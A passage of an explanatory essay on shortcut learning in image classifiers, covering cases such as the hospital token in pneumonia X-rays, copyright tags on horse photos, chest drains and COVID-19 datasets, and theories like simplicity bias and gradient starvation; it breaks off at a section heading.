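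They decided to investigate the hospital as a cue after they had trained the pneumonia networks and compared their scores across sites. They added the ranking by hospital alone, which had an AUC of 0.861, later, after outside reviewers had seen the analysis. The paper states, "This study did not have a prospective analysis plan", as does the July 2018 preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. Exploring data this way is fine, but it means that the paper isn't a record of a prediction that came true.

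The clearest case of a result nobody foresaw came from within Mount Sinai. The researchers trained a network to identify which department had taken a portable X-ray, and it was right for all 5,805 test images from the inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. The department could serve as a cue for diagnosis because 41.1% of the inpatient images showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency ones.

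The explanation was that the wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital stored the Fujifilm images with the colours inverted, so that air looked white, and with distinctive text on them. The difference is obvious when images from the two scanners are side by side, but the researchers say they noticed it only after reviewing the images by hand, although they had worked closely with the data and several of them worked at Mount Sinai.

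Even so, they showed only that a network could use the scanner to identify the department, not that the pneumonia network used it.

### The metal token

The same distinction applies to the marker in the corner, which the paper calls a metal token and which shows which side of the patient is which. The famous pictures of it are heatmaps, which show the parts of an input that contributed most to a model's output. They come from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for 99.95% of NIH test X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. A network trained for that task would be expected to use a token that differs between hospitals, so the heatmaps are weak evidence about whether the pneumonia network used it too.

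Even the hospital-naming network probably didn't need the token. Its last layer divides a picture into a grid of 49 regions. For 100 NIH X-rays, the researchers counted the regions that were each enough for the network to identify the source as NIH with at least 95% certainty. The average was 35.7, and no picture had fewer than 21. The corners were especially informative, but most of the picture contained clues, and the researchers concluded that networks "did not require this indicator".

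That count is weaker evidence than it seems. By the last layer of a convolutional network, each region also contains information from the pixels around it, so a token in the corner could affect several regions. Removing the corners is a better test, and later researchers have done this with other collections of X-rays.

Compton and colleagues cropped each picture to its centre. From a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, a network could tell two of their datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. A patch that small contains no token and hardly any anatomy. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, converted pictures from the same four datasets to one format and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners with black squares. Their best network still named the right dataset about 99% of the time, and it did almost as well when they removed everything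 except the heart, the lungs and the tissue around them.

These results show that a network can recognise a dataset without the token. It could instead be using the scanner, the processing, or a real difference between the patients, and the results don't show which. Dack and Dai's networks reached 88.6% using only the outlines of organs, which suggests that the patients' bodies or positions differed too.

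### How the story changed

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) helped make the study a standard example of shortcut learning. They write that the pneumonia model could recognise individual hospital systems with "near-perfect accuracy", and they mention the token as one example of how. Calling it an example is fair, since the token was one possible route. But they wrongly credit the pneumonia model with the accuracy of the network trained to name hospitals.

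Their first figure presents the hospital token as the shortcut, rather than just as an example. It uses a picture adapted from Zech and colleagues, gives the task as "Recognize pneumonia", and describes the shortcut as "Looks at hospital token, not lung". However, the picture comes from a network whose task wasn't to recognise pneumonia.

Geirhos and colleagues also say that the model made reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The scores don't support this. The joint network scored 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients, 0.733 among NIH patients and 0.815 at Indiana, and recognising the hospital couldn't have raised any of these scores. The 0.815 was also higher than either single-hospital network scored at Indiana, though that comparison is uncertain because there were few cases. The network may have used other spurious cues within each hospital, but it had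 learned something besides where the X-ray came from. The quoted description does fit the ranking by hospital alone, but that wasn't a neural network.

The story became simpler in later versions. In *Shortcuts*, a 2020 article for a general audience in The Gradient, three of the same authors wrote that the classifier "only looked at token types". Palepu (2022) cites Geirhos and colleagues for a pneumonia model that relied on "watermarks indicating the hospital". The token was a piece of metal that was there when the technician took the X-ray, not a watermark in the digital image. The tank story changed similarly, although the X-ray story has an original study that anyone can check.

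### Evidence that disease networks do use markers

The simplified story is wrong about what the study showed, but it might be partly right about pneumonia networks. The best evidence for it is in *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, an essay John Zech himself wrote soon after the preprint. Its heatmaps come from a network trained to diagnose diseases using only NIH data.

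Zech starts with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. In one X-ray, the network gave weight to the heart, as it should, but also to the word "PORTABLE" printed on the image and to the marker showing the patient's left side. In an X-ray from a regular scanner, the area around the marker lowered the predicted chance of disease. Zech interprets this to mean that the network had learned that patients who need a portable scanner are more likely to have an enlarged heart.

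The pneumonia examples are worse. The network gave one patient a 5% chance of pneumonia, which was at the 97.5th percentile for this dataset. The lower edges of the image counted most towards pneumonia, and two of the most worrying areas of the right lung counted against it. In another case, the part of the lung that looked like pneumonia counted heavily against it, while the "PORTABLE" label, the side markers and the edges counted in favour.

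Zech had found a disease network that seemed to use markers. All of its training data came from NIH, so it couldn't have been using them to tell one hospital from another. It could have used them to infer which scanner a technician had used, and from that how ill the patient was likely to be. A network that had learned which hospital has the most pneumonia would not do well at a new hospital. But Zech expects a network that recognises portable scans to do reasonably well there, because doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for very ill patients.

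Zech showed only a handful of heatmaps, and a heatmap can't establish what the network would have predicted without the label. The NIH dataset also doesn't record which scans were portable, so he couldn't check how strongly portable scans correlated with each disease.

He did notice that the network seemed to rely on these features more for pneumonia than for an enlarged heart, and suggested this was because pneumonia is harder to see. Compton and colleagues later found a similar difference. Adding a second hospital's data nearly always helped their networks detect enlarged hearts, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. They offered the same explanation, though they said there could be many others.

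### The hospital and the token as predictions

There is strong evidence that pneumonia networks can use the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue when pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than another. The five-group experiment shows this for Mount Sinai and NIH, and Compton and colleagues found the same pattern in other data. The underlying problem remains. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network that could tell four widely used X-ray datasets apart almost perfectly. They also trained seven types of network to detect diseases, and these did substantially worse on datasets they hadn't trained on.

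Someone could have predicted the hospital cue before any training. The labels gave each hospital's pneumonia rate, and simple arithmetic would have shown that predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.86. Torralba and Efros had already shown that classifiers can recognise which collection a picture came from. Together, these facts support a prediction about the hospital specifically, rather than a general warning about equipment or sites. They don't guarantee that a network will use the hospital as a cue, but they would have given good reason to expect it.

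The same reasoning wouldn't have led anyone to the token, because pneumonia rates contain no information about how a network will recognise a hospital. The later experiments show that a network has plenty of other ways to do so. Someone who looked through the X-rays could have listed the token as a candidate, but would have had little reason to pick it over the scanner or the image processing. The published results also don't show that this guess would have been right. Researchers could test it by covering the token in X-rays from one hospital, or replacing it with the other hospital's token, and checking whether the pneumonia network's predictions change, but Zech and colleagues didn't report such a test.

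## Other cases in real data, and how each cue was found

The metal token became famous even though nobody showed that the pneumonia network used it. In several other well-known cases, researchers changed the cue and the classifier's predictions changed too, so there is much less doubt that the classifier was using it. The cases differ in how early someone could have named the cue and in what they would have needed to know to do so.

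### The tag on the horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. The task is to say which of twenty kinds of object, such as boats, cars and horses, a picture contains. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two classifiers on it. One used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small patches from all over the picture. The other was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They seemed about equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

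The heatmaps showed that the network gave weight to the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier gave almost all of its weight to the bottom left corner. The researchers looked closely at that corner and found a small copyright tag.

Much the same team reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) that about 20% of the horse pictures had tags like this. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. Erasing the tag made almost no difference to the network.

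According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers had collected the pictures automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a watermark. Neither the organisers nor the contestants noticed the watermarks for many years, though anyone who looked through fifty of the horse pictures would have seen about ten watermarks.

But someone who spotted the tag in 2007 and predicted that classifiers would rely on it would have been right about the Fisher vector classifier and wrong about the network. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag partly because it summarises each region of the picture separately, which makes a tag that is always in the same region easy to use, and partly because its training set was small. They suggest that the network didn't rely on the tag because it had already learned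 from ImageNet what horse-like animals look like. These explanations are plausible, but the team came up with them after seeing the result.

People foresaw that classifiers might use context, meaning whatever surrounds the object. Bach and colleagues note that researchers were already speculating during the PASCAL competition about how much classifiers used it, and say that one would expect a Fisher vector classifier to do so because it processes the whole picture at once. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mostly by the water below them, and when Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it an image of a shipwreck on land, it classified the image as an aeroplane. Someone thinking about context could easily have guessed that a classifier would use water, but probably not a copyright tag.

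The network used padding to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the border, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. They missed the cue when they inspected heatmaps for all twenty kinds of object by eye, and found it only when they used a program to group heatmaps with similar patterns. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's answers, which confirmed that it was using the cue.

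### Rulers, ink and chest drains

Medical images often contain traces of what a doctor already thought or did. Dermatologists are more likely to measure a skin lesion if it worries them, so a ruler in the picture is a clue to the diagnosis. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, reported that their classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. They noticed this after training and described it in a short article as an observation, not an experimental result.

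Julia Winkler and colleagues later tested this by adding scale bars to pictures of skin lesions. According to the abstract in Physician's Weekly, the bars did not significantly change how many melanomas a classifier caught, but four of them cut its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, to between 0% and 43.9%.

The same group had already tested the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers of a classifier approved in Europe as a medical device on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without ink. The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the moles without ink and 58 with it, so the false-positive rate rose from about 16% to 54%.

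This is closer to foresight than the horse case, because the researchers named the ink as a possible cue and then designed a study to test it. But they were testing a finished product, and doctors were already photographing lesions with ink on them. We also can't tell from this result how often dermatologists guess cues correctly, since a study in which the ink made no difference would have attracted much less attention.

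Chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, are the best example of a cue that someone with the right expertise could see in the data. The radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner looked through the images in ChestX-ray14, the NIH's public dataset, and noticed that many of the patients labelled as having a collapsed lung had already been treated for it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that most of the collapsed-lung images contained a chest drain.

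According to *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), they also found that a classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The 2022 paper's own classifiers, trained on 24,000 images, showed a similar but smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Patients without a drain are the ones who most need the diagnosis, so the overall score of 0.87 made the first classifier look more useful than it was.

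A gap like this could have other causes, because patients with drains may differ from those without in ways that make their X-rays easier to classify. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) has more direct evidence. Its classifiers were consistently more confident that a patient had a collapsed lung when the X-ray showed a drain, even for patients labeled as not having one. For those patients, this is close to a conflict test. Erasing the drains and checking whether the confidence fell would be a better test still.

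A person could suspect the drains without training a network, but only if they knew what a chest drain looks like and that it is inserted after the diagnosis. A programmer looking at the same images might not know this. The dataset was still causing difficulties in November 2026, when *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* cited Oakden-Rayner's findings as the reason for repeating its main experiment on other X-rays, in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung.

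### Animals in unfamiliar places

For *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) suspected from the start that classifiers would use the background as a cue, and they built a dataset to test this. The pictures come from twenty camera traps, cameras that biologists leave outdoors to photograph passing animals. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and a classifier can learn which animals tend to appear in front of which background. The researchers trained classifiers on pictures from some of the locations and tested them on the others. The classifiers did poorly at the new locations.

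This counts as foresight at the level of a cue family, because the prediction was about backgrounds in general and didn't specify which feature of a background a classifier would use. The evidence is also less specific than the evidence about ink. A new location changes the lighting as well as the background, and no test kept the animal the same and changed only the background. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, say that accuracy can fall "catastrophically" in a new region. They attribute this to both the backgrounds and species that the classifier had never seen, but only the backgrounds could be a shortcut.

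*WildIng* (January 2026) used the same dataset, along with pictures from the Serengeti, to test whether wildlife classifiers stay accurate on a different continent.

### What the COVID-19 models did with a published warning

The hospital X-ray study gave evidence that a network can exploit differences between hospitals, and by 2020 it had been in print for more than a year. The pandemic then led hundreds of teams to build classifiers for the same new disease at almost the same time, which makes 2020 a natural test of what a published warning achieves.

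Many of the teams took their positive and negative cases from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated a typical dataset of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2021. The dataset's COVID-19 cases were 408 X-rays that other people had gathered from scientific articles and websites. Its negative cases came from the NIH dataset, which comes from a single hospital.

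In the hospital X-ray study, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. In this dataset, every positive case came from one source and every negative case from the other, so ranking by source alone would give a perfect AUC of 1. Anyone could have worked this out from the dataset's description before training a network.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way as the published models and tested them on a second dataset from Spain. The networks did very well on the internal test but lost half of their predictive performance on the external one. For a nearly perfect network, that would mean an AUC of about 0.75, halfway between perfect and guessing. Simpler networks had the same problem. The original networks still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so differences in labelling are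 less likely to explain the drop.

Although the researchers were studying shortcuts, they underestimated how many the Spanish dataset would contain. They expected fewer spurious cues because the positive and negative cases came from the same region and the same research group had published both sets. But networks trained on the Spanish data also did well internally and badly on the other dataset, apparently because the negative cases came from one hospital and the positive cases came from several, in a different period.

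#### Which cues the networks used

Heatmaps highlighted several possible spurious cues, including the side markers, arrows that someone had drawn on the published images, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. The researchers also trained a second type of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network often added or removed side markers, but it also changed how cloudy the lungs looked. Cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, so the classifiers had valid evidence available too.

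Then the researchers swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. This multiplied the odds that the network gave for COVID-19 in the negative patient by about a million, and divided the odds for the positive patient by about 280. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700. For comparison, the researchers made 1,000 random changes of the same size, and very few had as large an effect. The figures come from individual pictures and might not be typical, but the edits show that these networks used both the markers and the shoulders.

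The hospital X-ray study did not include a test like the marker swap. Someone who had read that 2018 study, or just looked at its heatmaps, could have correctly predicted in early 2020 that COVID-19 networks would use side markers. But the prediction would have been incomplete, because a developer who covered the markers would have left the shoulders and the edges of the picture in place. The safer lesson from the study was to take positive and negative cases from the same hospitals, which deals with all of these cues without anyone having to identify them. DeGrave and Janizek recommend this in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

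An external test wouldn't have revealed every spurious cue either, because the positioning differences were similar in both datasets and a network could therefore use them to score well on both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

#### How common the mistake was

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed the COVID-19 imaging papers that appeared between January and early October 2020. Their search found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant and 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. (The final version has 62, according to the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*.) They judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use. Some of their counts are directly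 relevant to the warning:

- 54 of the 61 papers had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the others were unclear in at least one.
- 47 used only internal tests. Another 13 reported external ones, but one of these had tested its model on data that it had also trained on.
- 16 used a particular set of pneumonia X-rays as their comparison group, usually without mentioning that the patients were all children aged one to five.

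A network trained to distinguish adults with COVID-19 from small children with pneumonia can do well just by recognising children. Only 22 of the 61 papers were about diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays, so the share of those papers with this problem was probably much higher than 16 in 61.

Roberts and colleagues describe an early test of these datasets by Maguolo and Nanni, who posted their paper in April 2020. Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from the X-rays completely and could still identify which collection an image came from, with AUCs between 0.92 and nearly 1.

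So the warning wasn't enough. It is harder to say why. It is also hard to say how many teams the warning did help, because nobody can count the models that researchers decided not to build. Some authors may not have known where their images came from. Roberts and colleagues describe "Frankenstein datasets", assembled from other datasets and released under new names, so that a team could train and test on the same images without realising. Other teams may have known about the risk and gone ahead because those were the only images they could get early in a pandemic. The problem was foreseeable, even though the warning didn't prevent it.

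Later work has found more cues in the same data. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) also reported shortcuts, in networks that compared 655 COVID-19 X-rays with 1,069 pneumonia X-rays from before the pandemic. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each look for one type of cue. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals.

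Better data also produced less impressive but more consistent results. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own source and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three external datasets. Many of the 2020 papers had reported accuracies above 90%, which should probably have made people suspicious because the disease is often hard to see on an X-ray.

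### Recorded race, and a cue nobody could name

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from medical images. On chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals outside the training data. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* points out that nobody had known this was possible.

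The researchers then tested whether the obvious explanations, such as body size, could predict race on their own. None did so well. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diseases and breast density each gave 0.61. The networks could still predict race from different parts of the image, and from images with much of the fine or coarse detail filtered out. These tests did not identify what the networks were using.

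Because race was the label, this study shows only that networks trained to diagnose disease could use race as a shortcut, not that they do. Using this shortcut would matter wherever a disease is more common, or doctors diagnose it more often, in one group than another.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and didn't transfer well, and the experiments suggested that the networks relied on other known differences between the groups of patients. The same explanation may not apply to X-rays, where predictions of race did hold up elsewhere.

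In this case, experts in medical imaging failed to predict even the family of cues the networks would use. They listed candidate cues, but still couldn't find the answer among them when they had the trained networks to examine.

### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

The table sets out who named each cue, at what stage and how.

| Images | Cue | Named by | Stage | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
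| Horses | Copyright tag | Bach and colleagues | After training | Heatmap, then looking at the picture |
| Aeroplanes | Padding at the edges | Lapuschkin and colleagues | After training and a failed search by eye | Automatic sorting of heatmaps |
| Skin lesions | Ruler | Narla and colleagues | After training | Noticing a pattern in the answers |
| Skin lesions | Surgical ink | Winkler and colleagues | After training, before the test | Domain knowledge, then an experiment |
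| Collapsed lungs | Chest drain | Oakden-Rayner | Before anyone measured the effect | Looking at images with domain knowledge |
| Wild animals | Background (a family) | Beery and colleagues | Before training | Domain knowledge |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Side markers, shoulder position | DeGrave and colleagues | After a failed external test | Heatmaps, then editing pictures |
| Recorded race | Unknown | Nobody | | Tests of candidates, without success |

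The researchers named a cue before training only in the wildlife case, and there they named a family of cues, not a specific one. The table isn't a fair sample of shortcuts, though, because a case becomes famous only if someone finds the cue and can describe it easily. Tags, rulers, ink and drains have names and definite places in the picture, so a heatmap can show them and readers understand them immediately. The snow is just as easy to show and describe in the case of the classifier that used it to tell huskies from wolves, which was deliberately built to fail.

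A heatmap is a poor way to find sharpness or contrast, because neither has a particular place in a picture, and few people would retell a story about them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (October 2026) describes a similar gap in the usual medical checks, which compare a model's accuracy across categories in the patients' records, such as sex, and so miss any property of the image that nobody recorded.

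In the 2025 study by Rafferty and Rajan, the best disease network on each of the four X-ray datasets had an internal AUC between 0.848 and 0.944. Scores fell on external data, especially the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds the sick patients without raising many false alarms. For networks trained on one of the datasets, this measure fell by as much as 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that drop could come from differences in labelling or in how common each disease was. But the datasets are also easy to tell apart, so the networks had plenty of cues to exploit, and we can't tell from the drops in score which ones they used.

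This selection makes particular cues look more foreseeable than they are. Cues that are easy to describe afterwards are also the easiest to imagine beforehand, so a list of famous cases contains many cues that sound obvious. If most shortcuts are more like the padding or the sharpness, someone who studies this list to predict the next shortcut will do worse than the list would lead them to expect.

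Reported cases are also biased in the other direction, because when a developer foresees a cue and removes it before training, nobody writes a case report. A radiologist who foresees that a classifier could use chest drains as a cue, and removes every X-ray that shows one, won't appear in any table of failures. Famous cases also leave out wrong predictions, such as one that someone might have made about the network and the horse tag.

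## Theory of which cue a network will use

One classifier trained on the PASCAL horse photographs relied on the copyright tag, and another ignored it. Predicting this difference would have required a theory of how training leads a model to one cue over another. Researchers have proposed several such theories since 2018, mostly for neural networks. At their best, these theories can predict which of two given cues a network will learn first, but someone still has to think of the cues.

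### Why the training data leave the choice open

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. The loss depends only on the answers, so two rules that give the same answers on every training example have the same loss, whatever cues they use. In the stars and moons pictures, for example, a rule based on shape and a rule based on location had the same loss.

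Mucsányi and colleagues call a dataset diagonal when its cues always agree. For example, if each shape always has its own colour, all the examples fall on the diagonal of a grid with shapes as rows and colours as columns. They imagine an adversary who waits until training is over and then chooses as the task whichever cue the model didn't learn. So no training method can guarantee a good result without extra information, such as a few examples in which the cues disagree. They add that conference papers often claim to succeed without such information, but usually rely on a hidden assumption.

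Real cues rarely match the label perfectly, so the training data usually contain some evidence against relying on them. If a cue is wrong for 5% of the training examples, a rule that uses only that cue misclassifies them, which raises the loss. But a large network can bring the loss back to about zero by using the cue for most examples and memorising the exceptions. Li and colleagues note that a network relying on colour has to do something like this, because colour can't separate two examples that have the same colour but different labels.

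### A model with two weights

A very small model shows what breaks the tie. The label y is either +1 or −1. Cue A equals 3y and cue B equals y, so each matches the label perfectly. The model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results:

output = w_A × 3y + w_B × y = (3w_A + w_B) y.

The loss is (3w_A + w_B − 1)², the squared difference between the output and y. It is zero whenever 3w_A + w_B = 1. The model could therefore reach zero loss using only B (w_A = 0, w_B = 1), only A (w_A = 1/3, w_B = 0), or any of infinitely many mixtures of the two.

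Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss, making larger changes to weights that affect the loss more. Here the output is three times as sensitive to w_A as to w_B. If both weights start at zero, w_A therefore grows three times as fast, so w_A = 3w_B throughout training. Training stops when 3w_A + w_B = 9w_B + w_B = 1, which gives w_B = 0.1 and w_A = 0.3. Cue A then supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, or 90%, of the output.

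In a conflict test with A reversed, the output is

0.3 × (−3y) + 0.1 × y = −0.8y,

which has the opposite sign to y, so the model follows A.

The two cues have the same predictivity, which is how reliably a cue indicates the label in the training data. They differ in availability, which is how easily a model can extract a cue from its input. In this model, availability depends only on the cue's units. Rescaling A to y/3 doesn't change the information it contains, but B then supplies 90% of the output.

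The starting weights also affect which cue the model uses. If training starts with w_A = 0 and w_B = 1, the loss is already zero, so the weights don't change and the model uses only B.

### Simplicity bias

Which cue a neural network uses depends on more than the size of the cue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied networks' tendency to learn simple rules. It measured a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that cue alone allows. If one class has positive values of the cue and the other has negative values, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands, it needs four.

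One theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer (a single layer between input and output). The data contain one simple cue and one cue with three bands, both perfectly predictive, and the other inputs are noise. With high probability, training gives the simple cue a much larger weight and leaves the weights on the banded cue near their tiny starting values. This holds even when the gap between the classes is much narrower along the simple cue. Ranking these cues by how widely they separate the classes could therefore mispredict which one the network will use.

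The effect was extreme in experiments with larger networks. The researchers gave one network a single simple cue and 249 complex ones, each perfectly predictive. Scrambling all 249 complex cues did not change how well the network ranked the examples, while scrambling the simple cue made its ranking no better than chance.

Simplicity could even outweigh predictivity. In another dataset, the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex cue allowed 100%. The networks ignored the complex cues and scored about 95%, although they reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple cue.

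The bias toward simple cues would be very useful for forecasting if spurious cues were always simpler than the intended ones, but Shah and colleagues offer that only as a hypothesis. It is plausible for a hospital's marker, which looks much the same in every X-ray, while pneumonia varies. However, counting straight pieces measures simplicity only when each cue is a number that can be plotted, and "looks like pneumonia" is not. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature, so earlier researchers had demonstrated the bias on partly artificial datasets.

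A cue can also be defined as simple if a short program can compute it. Mucsányi and colleagues describe researchers who approximated the length of that program by finding the smallest network that could memorise the labels the cue would give. This works for pictures but requires training networks on every candidate cue.

Without such measurements, theory supports only a broad forecast. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) summarises earlier findings that convolutional networks depend too much on the surface statistics of images, and that networks first learn functions that change slowly as the input changes. One could reasonably infer from these findings that a network will use a cue such as colour or texture, but this predicts only the family of cues.

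### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the other cues later. One explanation is that if the first cue is enough to make the network confident in the right labels, little training signal remains for learning the others. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the model gives the right label a high probability. Each example pushes on the weights in proportion to one minus that probability. With two classes, this factor is about 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.01, fifty times smaller, once the network gives the right label a probability of 99%.

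*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation and proved a bound for a simplified network. Suppose that every example of a class contains one feature, a fraction λ of them also contain a second, and neither feature ever appears in the other class. Training stops when the network is at least 1 − δ confident about every example of the class. Its confidence in an example that contains only the second feature is then at most

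1 / (1 + e^(−λ log((1 − δ)/δ))).

If the second feature appears in a tenth of the examples and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the bound is 72%, so the network's confidence in the second feature stays limited even though that feature perfectly predicts the class.

The researchers then brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, which made brightness a perfect cue, much as in Fredkin's objection about the tanks. A network trained on these photographs scored 100% on new ones edited the same way and 43.2% on unedited ones, slightly worse than guessing. It had apparently learned only brightness, even though the training photographs still showed whiskers and ears.

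*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines starvation more generally, by how strongly each feature affects the network's output. One feature starves another if making the first stronger weakens the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features differ in strength and training couples them, so that learning one affects learning the other. The proof assumes two classes, two features and an extremely wide network.

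The paper also shows that a slight change in the data can change which cues a network uses. In a toy problem, each example was a point on a plane, and the two classes formed interlocking curves. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both the horizontal and vertical positions. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a line could just separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training and a different architecture didn't change this. Someone who knew both cues but had only a rough description of the data could easily have predicted the wrong result.

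### The kernel account

The most detailed recent theory uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that takes two inputs and measures how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. For each weight, it multiplies the output's sensitivity to that weight on one input by its sensitivity on the other, then adds up the products. For the two-weight model, the kernel of two examples with labels y and y′ is 9yy′ + yy′. Cue A contributes nine times as much as cue B, so it ends up producing 90% of the output.

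In an extremely wide network, the kernel barely changes during training, so someone could calculate it beforehand. It splits into patterns of answers across the examples, called eigenfunctions, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the examples reinforce that pattern. If training uses squared error and the output starts at zero, the error in pattern i after time t is

(error at the start) × e^(−ηλ_i t),

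where λ_i is the eigenvalue and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Patterns with large eigenvalues are therefore the first to fit.

If cue A in the two-weight model matches the label only 90% of the time, while B always matches, the eigenvalues averaged over the examples are about 9.7 and 0.34. A accounts for most of the pattern with the larger eigenvalue. By the formula, when training has removed 99% of the error in that pattern, 85% of the error in the other remains. At this point A still supplies about three quarters of the output when the cues agree, so the model follows A in a conflict test. Much longer training would reduce the weight on A to zero, because B alone fits every label, so even for this small model, predicting which cue it will follow requires knowing when training will stop.

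In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) applied this to shortcuts. They studied a linear network, which can only draw a straight boundary, on clustered data. They proved that larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues when the cluster centres are about equally far from zero. If most waterbirds in a dataset appear over water, those pictures form a large cluster, and the network quickly learns whatever they have in common.

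Lim and colleagues also showed that the advantage can survive training. If the cluster centres point in unrelated directions, the weight on a cluster's direction at the end is

πm / (V + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average spread within clusters. With m and V both equal to 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. With no spread at all, both get 1. So the shortcut's lasting advantage in this model comes from the variety within each cluster, as well as from the imbalance between clusters.

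#### Where its predictions held

To test the theory on ordinary networks, Lim and colleagues measured how closely a set of labels matched the patterns with large eigenvalues, and used this as a measure of availability. They compared the correct labels with "shortcut labels", the answers that a network relying on the shortcut would give. The shortcut labels had higher average availability on four datasets:

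- **Waterbirds:** birds over land or water, where 95% of the training pictures have the matching background.
- **CelebA:** celebrities' faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair and most of the blond people are women.
- **Colored-MNIST:** handwritten digits whose colour matches the label 95% of the time.
- **Patched-MNIST:** handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner that is equally predictive.

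The support is weaker than the four-out-of-four result suggests. For Waterbirds with cross-entropy, the average difference in availability was 0.015, smaller than the reported spread of 0.045 across five runs. On the coloured digits, the network learned the shortcut labels faster, but it later scored about 92% on a test where colour was useless, so it must have ended up relying mostly on the digits. The kernel therefore predicted what the network learned first better than what it finally used.

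For the photographs in Waterbirds and CelebA, the researchers worked out the shortcut labels by hand from the trained network's answers on the test set. That is a reasonable way to check an explanation, but these results weren't predictions either, because a forecaster wouldn't have had those answers.

#### Where they failed

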